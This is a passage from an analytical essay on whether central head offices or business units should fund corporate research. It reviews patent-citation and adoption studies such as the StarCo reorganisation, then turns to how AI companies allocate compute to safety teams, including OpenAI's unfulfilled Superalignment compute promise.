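Nelson later found his own argument incomplete. He wrote in 2006 that one cannot explain an institution mainly by the failings of an alternative. So the failure of business units to pay for the coating does not prove that a central lab would choose well. That also depends on how the lab's scientists pick their projects and what they know about the businesses.

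He also once believed that basic research was done with little thought of practical use, but his study of the transistor persuaded him that many scientists seek a deep understanding of a practical problem. Such research is common in materials science, cancer research and computer science. It is hard to classify under Rothschild's principle, which separates applied research, which customers should pay for, from basic research, which they should not. A House of Lords committee later wanted separate funding for "strategic" research, outside both the customer-contractor system and the usual support for academic science, according to The Scientist's *Britain Seeks Strategic Research Funds*.

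Arora and colleagues summarise a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which a superior gives up authority so that a subordinate can benefit from their own knowledge. This gives the subordinate more reason to look for good projects.

For example, a unit manager could spend 2 on finding out what her customers want, which would let her choose a project worth 5 to her unit instead of one worth 2. If the choice is hers, the information is worth 3, so she pays for it. If head office overrules her half the time, the information is worth only 1.5, which is less than it costs, so she doesn't pay for it. Head office then decides without knowing what the customers want.

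Likewise, a scientist may spend months learning whether a strange result is worth pursuing, but she probably won't if a business unit can cancel the work as soon as she finds out. The model therefore supports business-unit control when it matters most to learn what customers need, and central control when it matters most to learn what the science might make possible. A company that wants to learn both has to discourage one to some extent or divide the budget.

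### Predictions that data can test

These arguments lead to several predictions about companies' patents, spending and products. Most of those in the table come from Arora and colleagues, and the two about development come from Yang and colleagues.

| What to measure | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Range of technical fields that a patent draws on or influences | Wider under central control | Units ignore uses elsewhere in the company |
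| Citations of scientific papers in patents | More under central control | Units avoid research with a distant payoff |
| Total R&D spending | Higher under central control | Units turn down projects that mostly help others |
| Patents per dollar of R&D | More under central control | Improvements to existing products are harder to patent |
| Share of inventions that reach a product | Higher under unit control | Units tailor development to their own customers |
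| Duplicate development work | More under unit control | Each unit wants its own version |

The prediction about patents per dollar is a poor test of whether central research is better. Arora and colleagues note that a central lab may use patents to justify its budget, so it could apply for more of them without inventing more. The effect on sales is also hard to interpret. Business units should be good at improving products that customers already buy, but managers with more freedom may expand their businesses at the expense of profit.

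Arora and colleagues also predict that the least valuable project a business unit funds should be worth clearly more than it costs, because units turn down some good projects, while a central lab that has given in to its scientists' curiosity may fund projects worth less than they cost. An extra dollar could therefore do more good in a business unit even if the central lab's research is more valuable on average.

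Argyres and colleagues predict that if head office takes over more of the research budget, researchers seeking funding will look for partners in other units, because joint work is more likely to interest the whole company. Their patents should then become broader, perhaps after a delay while people get to know one another. A shift towards business-unit funding should have the opposite effect.

Comparisons between companies could show many of these patterns even if the payer made no difference. Companies with rich scientific opportunities are more likely to set up central labs, and they would probably produce broader patents however they paid for research. A change of payer within one company is better evidence, although it may coincide with a change in what head office wants, as it did at General Electric.

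## Does central money produce broader and longer-range research?

Economists usually test the prediction about breadth with patent citations. A patent cites earlier patents that bear on the invention, and later patents may cite it. The patent office also files each patent under a main technical class. The classes of the cited and citing patents therefore indicate whether an invention draws on several fields, such as chemistry, optics and medicine, or only on one, and whether engineers in many fields go on to use it.

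### Originality and generality

Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001), in *The NBER Patent Citations Data File*, described a database of almost 3 million American patents and more than 16 million citations, which made it much easier to study these trails. It includes two measures of breadth. **Originality** measures how widely the patents that an invention cites are spread across technical classes. **Generality** does the same for the later patents that cite the invention. The formula is the same for both:

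score = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

Each *s* is the share of the citations that fall in one class. The part in brackets is a concentration index, which economists also use to measure how much a few companies dominate a market.

Suppose four later patents cite a new coating, two of them in paints, one in batteries and one in medical devices. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their squares add up to 0.375, so the coating's generality is 0.625. Four citations can produce only five different scores:

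| Spread of the four citations | Sum of squared shares | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| All in one class | 1 | 0 |
| Three in one class, one in another | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Two in each of two classes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two in one class, one in each of two others | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Each in a different class | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A patent with a single citation always scores 0, while the highest possible score is 0.75 with four citations and 0.9 with ten. Patents with many citations therefore tend to look broader for arithmetical reasons. This affects the patents that Argyres and colleagues studied, which received an average of fewer than four citations in their first five years. The researchers allowed for it by including the number of citations in their statistical estimates. The formula also treats all classes as equally far apart, so a step from paint to varnish counts as much as a step from paint to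 medicine.

### Companies with different structures

Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared companies that organised their research centrally with companies that did not. They argued that central organisation makes it easier to coordinate research across business units, so the resulting inventions should have a larger and broader influence on later technology and draw on a wider range of technologies.

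The evidence supported the first prediction, but the results on the range of technologies that inventions drew on were mixed. One possible reason is that a researcher in a business unit can still read patents from any field. Her organisation may have more influence over whether people in other fields hear about her result and get a version they can use.

Argyres and Silverman also looked at research budgets and reporting lines separately, and found that the two complement each other in producing influential inventions. This evidence suggests that a lab that reports to head office but has to earn its money from the business units would get only part of the benefit. General Electric's lab was in roughly that position after 1986.

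This kind of comparison cannot show whether the central organisation or the broad research came first, and neither can the finding by Arora and colleagues that centralised research was broader and more scientific.

### Companies that changed who paid

Argyres, now working with Silverman and Luis Rios, partly avoided this problem by following 670 companies over 20 years. Ninety-six of them had answered the survey about head office's share of the R&D budget. The researchers added the rest, public companies in the same industries with at least 250 patents, to show how patenting was changing in each industry.

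Nobody had asked the added companies about their budgets, so the researchers assumed that the split between head office and the units stayed the same. They checked public sources for a random sample and found no changes. They also repeated the analysis with only the 96 surveyed companies and got similar results.

Their estimates compare each company's patents with its own patents in other years, after allowing for trends that affected all companies and for the company's size, R&D spending and number of patents. A move from research funded entirely by business units to research funded entirely by head office was associated with a rise of 0.063 in originality and 0.088 in generality, or about 8.5% and 17.8% of their respective averages of 0.74 and 0.49. The statistical evidence is stronger for generality.

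A patent with ten later citations, seven in one class and one in each of three others, has a generality of 0.48. If one of the seven moves to one of the other three classes, the score rises to 0.58. So the rise of 0.088 when a company changes completely from one payer to the other is equivalent to slightly less than one citation in ten moving to a different field.

Few companies made such a large change. If the relationship is proportional, a company that raised head office's share by 15 percentage points would have about 1.3% higher originality and 2.7% higher generality. Changing only who pays for the central lab would probably have an even smaller effect. In the earlier example, where business units took over much of a central lab's funding, head office's share of all R&D fell by only 3.5 points. By the same calculation, generality would fall by about 0.6%, which no study of this size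 could detect. The estimates are therefore much more informative about a company's research as a whole than about labs like IBM's.

### New links between inventors

Central funding might broaden research by giving people a reason to work with colleagues in other units. To test this, Argyres and colleagues mapped which inventors in each company applied for patents together each year. The average company had about 47 clusters of inventors, with no joint applications between clusters.

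Their main measure was the share of inventors in the largest cluster. Suppose a company has ten inventors in clusters of four, three, two and one, so the largest has 40% of them. If someone in the cluster of four applies for a patent with someone in the cluster of three, the two clusters merge and the share rises to 70%.

A second measure, normalised entropy, also takes account of the smaller clusters:

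entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …) / log *C*

Each *p* is one cluster's share of the inventors, and *C* is the number of clusters. The result is 1 when all clusters are the same size and falls as inventors concentrate in one cluster. In the example, it falls from 0.92 to 0.73 when the two clusters merge.

The largest cluster contained an average of 57% of a company's inventors, and a complete move to head-office funding was associated with an increase of 18 percentage points in that share. Entropy also fell, and companies had broader patents when their inventors were better connected. Argyres and colleagues estimate that the new links account for 13–18% of the increase in breadth at companies that centralised. The rest may come from researchers choosing broader projects to win head-office funding, or from other changes at the same time.

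Even the 13–18% may be too high, because the maps and the breadth scores come from overlapping data. A single project with a chemist and an electrical engineer can merge two clusters and also produce a patent that cites both fields. In that case, the breadth came from the decision to start the project, not from the link.

Three or four years after a large move towards head-office money, companies' networks and patents differed clearly from those of other companies. The difference levelled off after five or six years. Argyres and colleagues think the delay makes it unlikely that managers simply ordered people to collaborate, since an order would have taken effect sooner. This is reasonable, although a team ordered to collaborate may still need a few years to invent something worth patenting.

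The delay may also be shorter than it looks. The largest cluster's share had already risen by 11 points after one year, compared with about 20 points eventually. Only seven companies had centralised on this scale, so a real early increase might not have been statistically significant.

### What happened when the units took over

Argyres and colleagues did not find that research became narrower when companies shifted funding from head office to business units. They had expected it to, as it should if the payer matters. The estimates for companies that reduced head office's share were close to zero (0.017 for originality and 0.014 for generality), compared with 0.077 and 0.096 for companies that raised it.

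Working relationships formed under central funding may outlast it. When a company centralises its research, a battery chemist has a new reason to look for partners in other units, and what she learns from them broadens her work. If the company later returns the money to the units, she may find new partners closer to her own product, but she can still call the people she knows elsewhere in the company. Research would then narrow slowly, as people retire or lose touch.

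This explanation is plausible. If it is right, managers could hand a company's research budget to the business units, see no loss of breadth for several years and mistakenly conclude that the change had done no harm.

The evidence that there was no narrowing is weak. Only nine companies moved more than 40 percentage points of their R&D funding to business units, and one of the two measures of their inventor networks showed more connection while the other showed less. For generality, the reported p-value of 0.92 implies a standard error of about 0.14, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.27 on either side of the estimate. That interval includes no change, but also a fall more than twice as large as the rise at companies that centralised. The interval for originality is narrower, about 0.08 on either side, but it still includes a fall roughly as large as the corresponding rise.

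Argyres and colleagues reported year-by-year estimates only for the companies that centralised, so a late narrowing in the other companies' patents would also have been easy to miss. If it began in the sixth year, the five earlier years would have diluted the change in the average.

Research at some companies may also have already been narrow. At IBM, for example, product businesses influenced research through joint programmes long before the survey began in 1991. If business units already influence what a central lab does, paying for all of it gives them less additional control.

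This result does not contradict the General Electric researchers who remembered shorter projects after 1986, because a two-year project can draw on as many fields as a ten-year one.

### Would the patents have become broader anyway?

Argyres and colleagues say they have not established cause, but they excluded companies that went through major mergers. They also left out inventors who first appeared after the budget changed, so the results do not simply reflect new staff. They used a directory of American labs to check that companies had not opened or closed labs at the same time. One drug company followed the same trend as its competitors until it centralised sharply in 1997, and its inventors became much better connected afterwards.

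This evidence does not rule out the possibility that a change in strategy led to both central funding and broader research. Corning, for example, moved control of R&D spending to head office when the whole company was trying to depend less on fibre optics. Its patents would probably have spread into more fields even if the divisions had kept control. The order of events does not rule out this explanation either, because a chief executive who wants broader research may change the budget first and get patents in more fields a few years later.

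The statistical controls could also have hidden part of a real effect. The estimates hold constant the number of scientific papers that a company's patents cite. If central funding leads researchers to do more science, and this makes their patents broader, the estimates would leave out some of the benefit.

Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, came closer to an experiment, although he asked a somewhat different question. He compared companies bought by conglomerates, which own several different kinds of business, with takeover targets whose deals had fallen through for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. The two groups should have been similar except that one ended up under a head office that divided money among many businesses.

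After conglomerates bought companies, the novelty of those companies' research, measured by average citations per patent, fell by about 60% relative to companies they did not buy. There was no such fall after mergers that did not create or enlarge a conglomerate. The drop was larger when the buyer was already moving a lot of money between its divisions. Inventors left at about the same rate in both groups, so the drop was mainly due to less influential work by those who stayed.

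Seru's explanation is that researchers know far more about a new idea than head office does. If head office can move the researchers' funding to another division, the researchers have a reason to exaggerate, and senior managers who expect this may avoid novel projects altogether. Some of the novel work may have moved elsewhere rather than ended, since the buyers formed more alliances and joint ventures with other companies.

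These results may not count against all central funding, because head offices use central money in very different ways. Bell Labs did not have to compete with Western Electric for its research money each year. In the conglomerates Seru studied, divisions competed for head office's money, and researchers could lose their funding if another division looked more promising. Central money may encourage adventurous research mainly when researchers can count on keeping it.

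Seru's *Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tended to have decentralised R&D budgets. This could be compatible with the work on breadth, because a patent with fifty citations in one field is novel by Seru's measure but narrow by the breadth measure. It fits less well with Argyres and Silverman, who found that inventions from centralised companies had larger as well as broader influence.

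The effect of central funding may depend on the kind of company. A conglomerate that owns a bakery chain and a chip factory has little science to share, so a central research budget would add competition for money without many useful new contacts. But Koh, Wang and You (2020) found that conglomerates got more innovation from their R&D spending than companies with a single line of business, particularly if their businesses used related technologies or senior executives coordinated their research. Koh and colleagues also confirmed, however, that companies became less innovative after a takeover.

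Eklund (2022), in *The knowledge‐incentive tradeoff*, describes the conflict in general terms: decentralised research lets a company use incentives more effectively, but less knowledge passes between its units. Argyres and colleagues studied the flow of knowledge, while Seru focused more on incentives, which may partly explain why they reached such different conclusions.

### How the company pays the head of research

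Central funding gives the head of research a large say in what a company studies, so their incentives should matter. In the late 1980s, many American companies reduced their central labs and began tying central research staff's pay to the company's economic goals. In 1992, the National Science Board, which advises the US government on science policy, complained that companies were putting current customers ahead of longer-run objectives, according to NBER's *Incentives to R&D Directors Improve Corporate R&D Performance*.

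Lerner and Wulf (2007), in *Innovation and Incentives*, examined how companies paid their heads of corporate R&D. Among companies with centralised research, those that gave these executives more long-term incentives, such as stock options and shares they could not sell for some years, had patents that were cited more often. These companies also seem to have had more patents, and more original ones. Short-term incentives appeared unrelated to any of these measures.

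This finding fits the earlier calculation, in which a chief executive who might soon leave turned down a project that would pay off in eight years. A research director with shares to sell in five years has a reason to care about results that arrive after the next annual review. NBER presents the finding as evidence against the National Science Board's complaint, although more heavily cited patents do not show that the research was longer-range.

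But the pay may not have caused the better patents. A company that expects a lot from its research may be more willing to offer stock options, and a director who knows the lab is close to a breakthrough has more reason to accept them. Stock options also reward anything that raises the share price, including a cut in research that investors like.

### What patents leave out

All of these studies cover only research that ends in a patent. To be patented, an invention has to be new, non-trivial and commercially applicable, and the company has to prefer a patent to secrecy. Hall and colleagues point out that nobody has systematic data on unpatented inventions, so it is hard to know how representative the patented ones are.

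The omissions affect both kinds of research. A business unit that finds a better way to run its furnaces may keep it secret, because a patent would disclose it to competitors. A central lab may publish its most fundamental work as scientific papers, as IBM's researchers did with relational databases. If the lab does not also patent that work, its score leaves out some of its broadest research.

Company averages also hide rare successes. The companies in the 670-company panel averaged about 145 successful patent applications a year. If one of those patents had a generality of 0.9 and the rest were typical, the company's average would rise by only about 0.003. A central lab that produced one invention as important as nylon and a thousand ordinary patents would look ordinary, although that one invention could justify the lab's whole budget. This is a serious weakness because, as Hall and colleagues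 note, a small number of patents account for much of the value of all patents.

Recent patents are a further problem because later inventors have not had time to cite them. The patent office took about two years on average to grant a patent, and more than three for some applications. Comparing patents from the same year, as Argyres and colleagues did, removes much of this bias. It removes less of the bias against research that others are slow to use, which may be the kind a central lab is best placed to do.

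Patents are a particularly poor guide to a project's time horizon. They give the application date but not when the project began or when its sponsors expected a product. The database includes the average age of the patents that each invention cites, but an engineer can cite a thirty-year-old patent in a project that takes a month. References to scientific papers are not much better, since a chemist may use recent science to fix a current product.

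Project proposals would be a better source, because they often state when the researchers expect to finish. With enough proposals, one could compare how long projects were expected to take before and after a company changed who paid for them, including projects that failed or never led to a patent. Interviewers came close to this at Raytheon when they estimated how much of the research paid for by business units had a horizon of more than five years, but a figure from one year cannot show whether the horizon had shortened.

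## Does money from business units raise adoption and company performance?

Patent citations show who built on an invention, but not whether anyone used it in a product. Few companies record this, and outsiders can rarely find out, because a phone or a car contains thousands of inventions and its maker has no reason to list them. Drugs are the main exception, since researchers can often match a drug to its patents. So there is much less data on whether business-unit money raises adoption than on whether central money broadens research.

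The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied the internal database of a large technology company they call StarCo to hide its identity. The database covers more than 60,000 inventions that employees reported over 30 years, including those StarCo never tried to patent.

### StarCo's central development unit

StarCo spent more than 10% of its revenue on R&D and, at its peak, employed over 30,000 people in R&D. For many years, a central lab did research with a five-to-ten-year horizon, while each business unit developed its own products. A former head of StarCo's patent department recalled that every project team made its own "Lego blocks" and kept asking for more resources.

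In the mid-2000s StarCo moved most development into a new central unit, which built technology that several product lines could share. The unit's projects took a year or more to reach the market. Few inventors changed location, and the central research lab remained separate. Some development stayed in the business units, mainly for product-specific features and for product lines with incompatible technology. The arrangement lasted four years, until StarCo reorganised again.

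Yang and colleagues collected more than 12,000 inventions that development staff reported in the four years before the change and the four years after it. About two-thirds came from the units that StarCo centralised. The researchers compared the change in these units' results with the change in the units that stayed decentralised. If a weak market had made all of StarCo's inventions less likely to reach a product, results would have worsened in both groups, and the comparison would have removed most of the effect.

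An invention counted as used if StarCo put it into at least one product or if it became part of an essential industry standard. The company recorded use only for inventions it had filed patent applications for, a little over 3,000 of the total. It used about 23% of them.

| Comparison | Centralised units: share used, before and after | Other units: share used, before and after | Relative change, raw | Relative change, adjusted |
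|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All inventions | 24.7%, 22.0% | 21.9%, 22.6% | −3.4 points | −7.1 points |
| Matched inventions | 25.9%, 20.4% | 20.7%, 21.6% | −6.4 points | −13.5 points |
| Hardware components | 22.1%, 15.0% | 21.9%, 22.6% | −7.8 points | −14.1 points |

For the second row, the researchers matched inventions by technology, year, number of inventors and whether they came from an official project. For the third, the only centralised team they included was the one that designed hardware components, because its work closely resembled what the business units were still doing. The estimate that centralisation made an invention 7 to 14 percentage points less likely to be used comes from the adjusted figures in the last column. A different statistical method gave 6 to 11 points.

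The adjusted figures are much larger than the raw ones, mainly because of a correction for which inventions StarCo chose to file. Without it, the adjusted falls are 3.6, 9.1 and 9.9 points, and the first could easily be due to chance. The correction uses the workload of patent specialists, who recommended fewer applications when they were busy, so some inventions went unfiled for reasons unrelated to their quality. It made the fall larger, although Yang and colleagues had worried that the uncorrected fall was exaggerated because the centralised units might be filing weaker inventions. This implies that some unobserved factor made inventions more likely to be filed but less likely to be used, which is odd if StarCo was trying to patent its best work.

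Industry standards seem to explain this oddity. When the researchers counted only use in products, it almost disappeared from the first two comparisons, and the falls were 7 to 11 points. This makes the result more convincing, because the estimate for all inventions no longer depends much on the correction. It also suggests that the central unit did relatively well at getting its work into standards but badly at getting it into StarCo's own products.

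The fall was much larger for technology that users could see, such as screens and menus, than for other technology, which may not have seen a fall at all. Engineers probably need to hear from customers more often when they design a menu than when they design a power supply. The former head of the patent department said that the new structure made R&D very efficient but "disconnected us from the client". StarCo's head of research recalled that people in the central unit developed features that no product ended up using.

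The researchers measured duplication by comparing the words in each invention's title with those in earlier titles. Titles from the centralised units remained about as similar to earlier ones as before, while titles from the other units became more similar. After adjustment, similarity in the centralised units fell relative to the other units by between 9% and 19% of the average score. So centralisation may have prevented an increase in duplication more than it reduced existing duplication. Similar titles are only a rough sign of duplicated work, but StarCo's patent specialists also became relatively less likely to find that a colleague had already invented the same thing.

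### How far StarCo's experience applies to funding

StarCo changed who had authority over development. Yang and colleagues do not report who paid for the work before or after, so we cannot attribute the fall in use to money alone. The engineers would still have lost touch with customers if StarCo had continued to charge the business units for the central unit's work. A company could also restore some of that contact without changing who pays, for example by using contact managers like IBM's.

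The study also covers only development. A business unit probably knows what its customers will want next year but may have little idea what they will want in ten years, so its control might do less for the adoption of long-range research. Or long-range research might gain more from that control, because its scientists have more time to drift away from anything a business could use. StarCo's central research lab went through no comparable change, so we can't tell from its records which is true.

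StarCo centralised technology that several products could share and left product-specific work in the business units, so the choice of what to centralise was not random. Handing over the general work let the remaining units concentrate on their own products, which may have made their inventions more useful. In one set of adjusted estimates for all inventions, the chance of use fell by about 2 points in the centralised units and rose by 3.5 points in the others, so more than half of the gap came from improvement in the units that StarCo did not centralise. In the hardware comparison, the centralised team's own results fell by 13 points, but that estimate depends on only a few hundred of the team's inventions.

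A lower rate of use does not necessarily mean the company got less from its engineers, because StarCo's records count an invention as used whether it went into one product or ten. Suppose the business units produce 100 inventions and use 25 of them, each in one product. A central unit produces another 100, and 18 of them are used, each in two products. The central unit's share is 7 percentage points lower, but its inventions are used 36 times rather than 25. Something like this could have happened at StarCo, since the central unit's purpose was to make technology for several product lines.

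StarCo moved development away from its business units, while many older labs moved closer to theirs. Taking engineers away from a product can quickly break working relationships, but new ones may take years to form after a central lab's budget is given to business units.

### Drug companies

Eklund looked at a similar trade-off in the drug industry between 1995 and 2015. Companies with decentralised R&D created more inventions than those with centralised R&D and were better at moving them through development, but their inventions were less novel on average. This partly agrees with the StarCo result, in that research controlled by smaller units seems to get further towards the market.

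But a drug that moves to the next stage of testing has not yet helped a patient or earned any money, and managers may push a weak drug forward for their own reasons. Eklund's appendices to the study report interviews with managers at 28 of the 49 companies. Research managers said their incentives tended to reward the number and progress of inventions rather than their quality. One objected that counting compounds was no way to encourage good science. If decentralised companies reward progress more strongly, as Eklund's argument suggests, some of their advantage may come from drugs that a more cautious company would have stopped.

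Another manager said that "business units do not make great drugs". A treatment that fails against one disease may work against another, but scientists in a unit devoted to the first disease may never find out. Managers also saw problems in centralised companies, where good work earned too little and people who performed badly kept their jobs.

Only about 11% of the companies interviewed, or roughly three of the 28, had decentralised R&D. The full sample had a similar share, so the comparison depends heavily on a few companies, even though Eklund followed them for many years and matched them with similar centralised ones. He inferred each company's structure mainly from the jobs on its executive team and checked it in interviews. Like the StarCo study, Eklund's study is better evidence about who runs research than about who pays for it.

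### Growth and market value

If business units choose research that customers want, their companies should eventually benefit. Arora and colleagues tested this with 1,290 American public companies and almost 595,000 patents. They measured decentralisation by the share of a company's patents that belonged to its subsidiaries rather than the parent. In interviews, research and patent managers said that a unit generally received the patents from projects it had managed and paid for. The measure therefore reflects funding more directly than those in the StarCo and drug studies, but it is still indirect. A division that is not a separate legal company can pay for research without owning any patents, and some companies assign patents to subsidiaries to save tax. The researchers counted the tax cases as centralised where they could identify them.

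On average, subsidiaries held about a third of a company's patents. The first column of figures compares a company with that average share to one whose subsidiaries held none. The second compares companies with and without a corporate lab.

| | A third of patents held by subsidiaries | Has a corporate lab |
|---|---:|---:|
| R&D spending | 10% lower | 17% higher |
| Patents, for the same past R&D | 5% lower | 20% higher |
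| Market value | 8.5% higher | 14% higher |
| Sales growth | 1 point higher | Higher |

Patents per dollar of R&D were about 6% lower in the more decentralised companies. That gap may be an underestimate, because a company that spends less on research can skip its least promising projects and should get more patents per dollar.

One explanation for the first column is that business units pay only for research they expect to use. They do less research and produce fewer patents, but investors value what they produce. This fits the theory that units turn down some worthwhile projects and central labs accept some worthless ones. However, the estimate of market value compares companies with the same accumulated R&D and the same stock of patents, so it leaves out whatever the decentralised companies lost by doing less research.

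Unit managers might also be expanding their businesses at the company's expense. For example, they could refuse to license a technology to a competitor even if the fees would be worth more to the company than the lost sales. This could explain faster growth, but it probably wouldn't explain why investors value the company more highly.

Success may also lead to decentralisation. Head office has little reason to interfere with a subsidiary that is growing quickly, and it may take control of research when business is bad, as Corning did after its telecom sales collapsed. Arora and colleagues found that companies rarely changed how they organised research, so they compared different companies instead of following each one through a change. They do not claim to have found a cause, and their results cannot show whether the freedom or the growth came first.

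Acquisitions can also distort the results. Suppose a company with $1 billion in sales buys a business with $100 million in sales and leaves the patents in the new subsidiary's name. The buyer's sales rise by 10% and its research looks more decentralised, although none of its own scientists has a new source of money. Its R&D spending may also look low for its size, since the price of the acquisition does not count as R&D.

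Arora and colleagues checked this by controlling for the share of each company's patents that it had acquired. The results on R&D spending and patents did not change, but acquired patents explained part of the higher market value, and companies with more of them also grew faster. Some companies may therefore succeed because they are good at buying technology, and let the businesses they buy keep their own patents. *Make, Buy, Organize*, a later article by the same researchers, examines how a company's structure relates to its use of outside knowledge.

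Subsidiary ownership of patents was linked more than three times as strongly with market value in companies that also had a corporate lab as in those without one. When subsidiaries own a third of the patents, which is the average share, the estimate implies a market value about 13% higher in companies with a lab and about 4% higher in the others. The link with sales growth was also much stronger in companies with a lab. Patents from a corporate lab were associated with higher market value when a subsidiary owned them and slightly lower market value when the parent did.

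Arora and colleagues interpret the patents that subsidiaries received from corporate labs as the result of projects that a business unit had chosen and paid for, which is very close to a business-unit contract. Under this arrangement, the lab's scientists can still share ideas across the company, and at least one business has a reason to use the result. These patents received 0.23 fewer citations than the labs' other patents, about half the gap of 0.49 between subsidiaries' and parents' patents outside the labs. Companies may therefore lose less of their influential research if they let units pay a central lab than if they move the research into the units.

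There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers counted a patent as coming from a corporate lab if at least one inventor lived in the same metropolitan area, so an engineer at a nearby factory could count as a lab scientist. They got similar results when they required every inventor to live there, but that rule could still include patents by factory engineers. Second, a business unit may choose to pay for the lab's most promising projects, so its money would be associated with higher value even if it did nothing to improve the research.

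### Did corporate labs make research more productive?

*The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms’ R&D Productivity* (Knott and Vinokurova, 2021) found that the share of public companies doing R&D that had a corporate lab rose from about 15% in 1975 to 35% in 1995, then fell slightly in 1997. The study used directories of American labs from 1975 to 1997, which listed whether each lab reported to the corporation or to an operating division. Its findings contradict the many accounts of industrial research that assume central labs declined in the 1980s and 1990s and that American companies became less innovative as a result. Membership of the main association for research managers did fall from the mid-1980s, which may have given people the impression that labs were disappearing.

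This is consistent with managers' memories of business units gaining power, because a lab can change its source of money and still report to head office. General Electric's lab would have counted as a corporate lab both before and after 1986. In the 1997 data, companies with labs were on average half as large as companies without them and about 40% younger, so they were not mostly giants like General Electric. Many may have been small technology companies whose lab reported to head office because they had only one business.

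Knott and Vinokurova then estimated how the labs affected research productivity, which they defined as the percentage increase in a company's revenue from a 1% increase in R&D. The average was about 0.11%. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $500 million in R&D could expect another $5 million of R&D to raise revenue by about $11.4 million.

When Knott and Vinokurova simply compared companies with and without labs, those with labs were slightly more productive two to four years later. The advantage disappeared when they compared each company with itself in other years. When they matched companies by size, age, R&D spending and patents, having a lab lowered productivity by 0.004, or 3.5% of the average. In the example, that would reduce the additional revenue from $11.4 million to about $11.0 million. They called the effect negligible and described their draft as very preliminary.

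Two conference abstracts, apparently from the same project, extend the directory data back to 1921 and give larger estimates. *The Impact of Industrial Research Labs on Firms’ R&D Productivity* reports a fall of 4.3%, and *The Report of Corporate Research Labs’ Death Was an Exaggeration* a fall of 4.7–11%. The first also describes case studies in three industries, each pairing a company with high research productivity and one with low. All three low-productivity companies had labs that were insular in some way.

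Insularity is a plausible explanation, and it resembles what managers said about General Electric's lab before Robb changed its funding. But three pairs of companies are too few to establish that it was the usual cause, and the estimates cover labs under every kind of funding. The estimates also seem to conflict with the higher market value that Arora and colleagues found in companies with corporate labs. Both findings could be right if companies with good scientific opportunities tend to open labs, since investors would value the opportunities even if the lab added little. A measure based on revenue may also miss research that takes more than a few years to produce revenue.

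### Adoption compared with breadth

The evidence that business-unit money raises adoption is weaker than the evidence that central money goes with broader research. StarCo's records measure adoption more directly than patent citations measure breadth, but they come from one reorganisation at one company, and the researchers did not track who paid. The evidence on breadth covers many more companies, including some that changed who paid.

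Business units probably use more of the development work they control, as the StarCo and drug-company results suggest. A unit's money is much less certain to have the same effect when the lab keeps control of the work, or when the research is ten years from a product. The evidence is also weak on how adoption changes when a company moves research money from head office to its units, since StarCo's reorganisation went in the opposite direction.

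## How AI companies pay for safety research

A safety team at an AI company studies or reduces the harm that the company's models could do. Product groups do not normally buy this work project by project, so the money seems to come from top management, as it did for research at Bell Labs. But safety researchers also need time on the company's AI processors, and whoever allocates that time can slow the team down without cutting its budget.

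Outsiders know little about either kind of support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai, into computing for R&D, other computing, staff and everything else. It could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest, and it has no separate category for safety. The most specific evidence comes from people who worked at OpenAI and from one week of figures that Anthropic published in September 2026.

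### Processors as a second budget

"Compute" is the industry's word for processing power. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, and some safety experiments need a good share of that number. To find out whether a training method makes a model less deceptive, for example, a researcher may have to train several versions of the model and test each one.

Suppose a team of 25 researchers, who cost $1 million a year each, wants 2,000 processors for three months. At $2 an hour per processor, the experiment would cost about $9 million, which a large AI company can easily afford. But if the company is already using all its processors to serve customers and train its next model, it has to take 2,000 of them away from that work. If it doesn't, it still pays the researchers about $6 million over those three months, and can accurately report that as safety spending even though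 the experiment hasn't run.

The team probably can't get around this by renting processors elsewhere. Large amounts of capacity are hard to find at short notice, and a company is unlikely to want copies of its unreleased models on computers it doesn't control.

Even very rich companies are short of processors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's securities filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, and he expected it to need more. A company with plenty of cash but too few processors gives up less by promising money than by promising compute.

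A company can also cut a safety team's compute allocation more quietly than its staff budget. Newspapers will probably report it if the company dismisses 25 safety researchers, but only the researchers and a few managers may know if it halves the number of processors they can use for three months.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had run the existing alignment team, led the new team. Most of the existing team joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

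In one sentence of its announcement, OpenAI promised the project "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Another sentence added "over the next four years". In both, the 20% applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it would buy later.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The table shows what each schedule would mean for an invented company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its supply every year. The figures in brackets are shares of the company's compute that year.

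| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% of all compute, including later purchases | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 |
| 20% of the original supply every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 |
| 5% of the original supply every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.3%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 |

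The first reading goes beyond what OpenAI wrote, but many people seem to have understood the promise that way. Under that reading, the promise is worth fifteen times as much as under either of the last two.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount from the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers could ask for extra processors, known as "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

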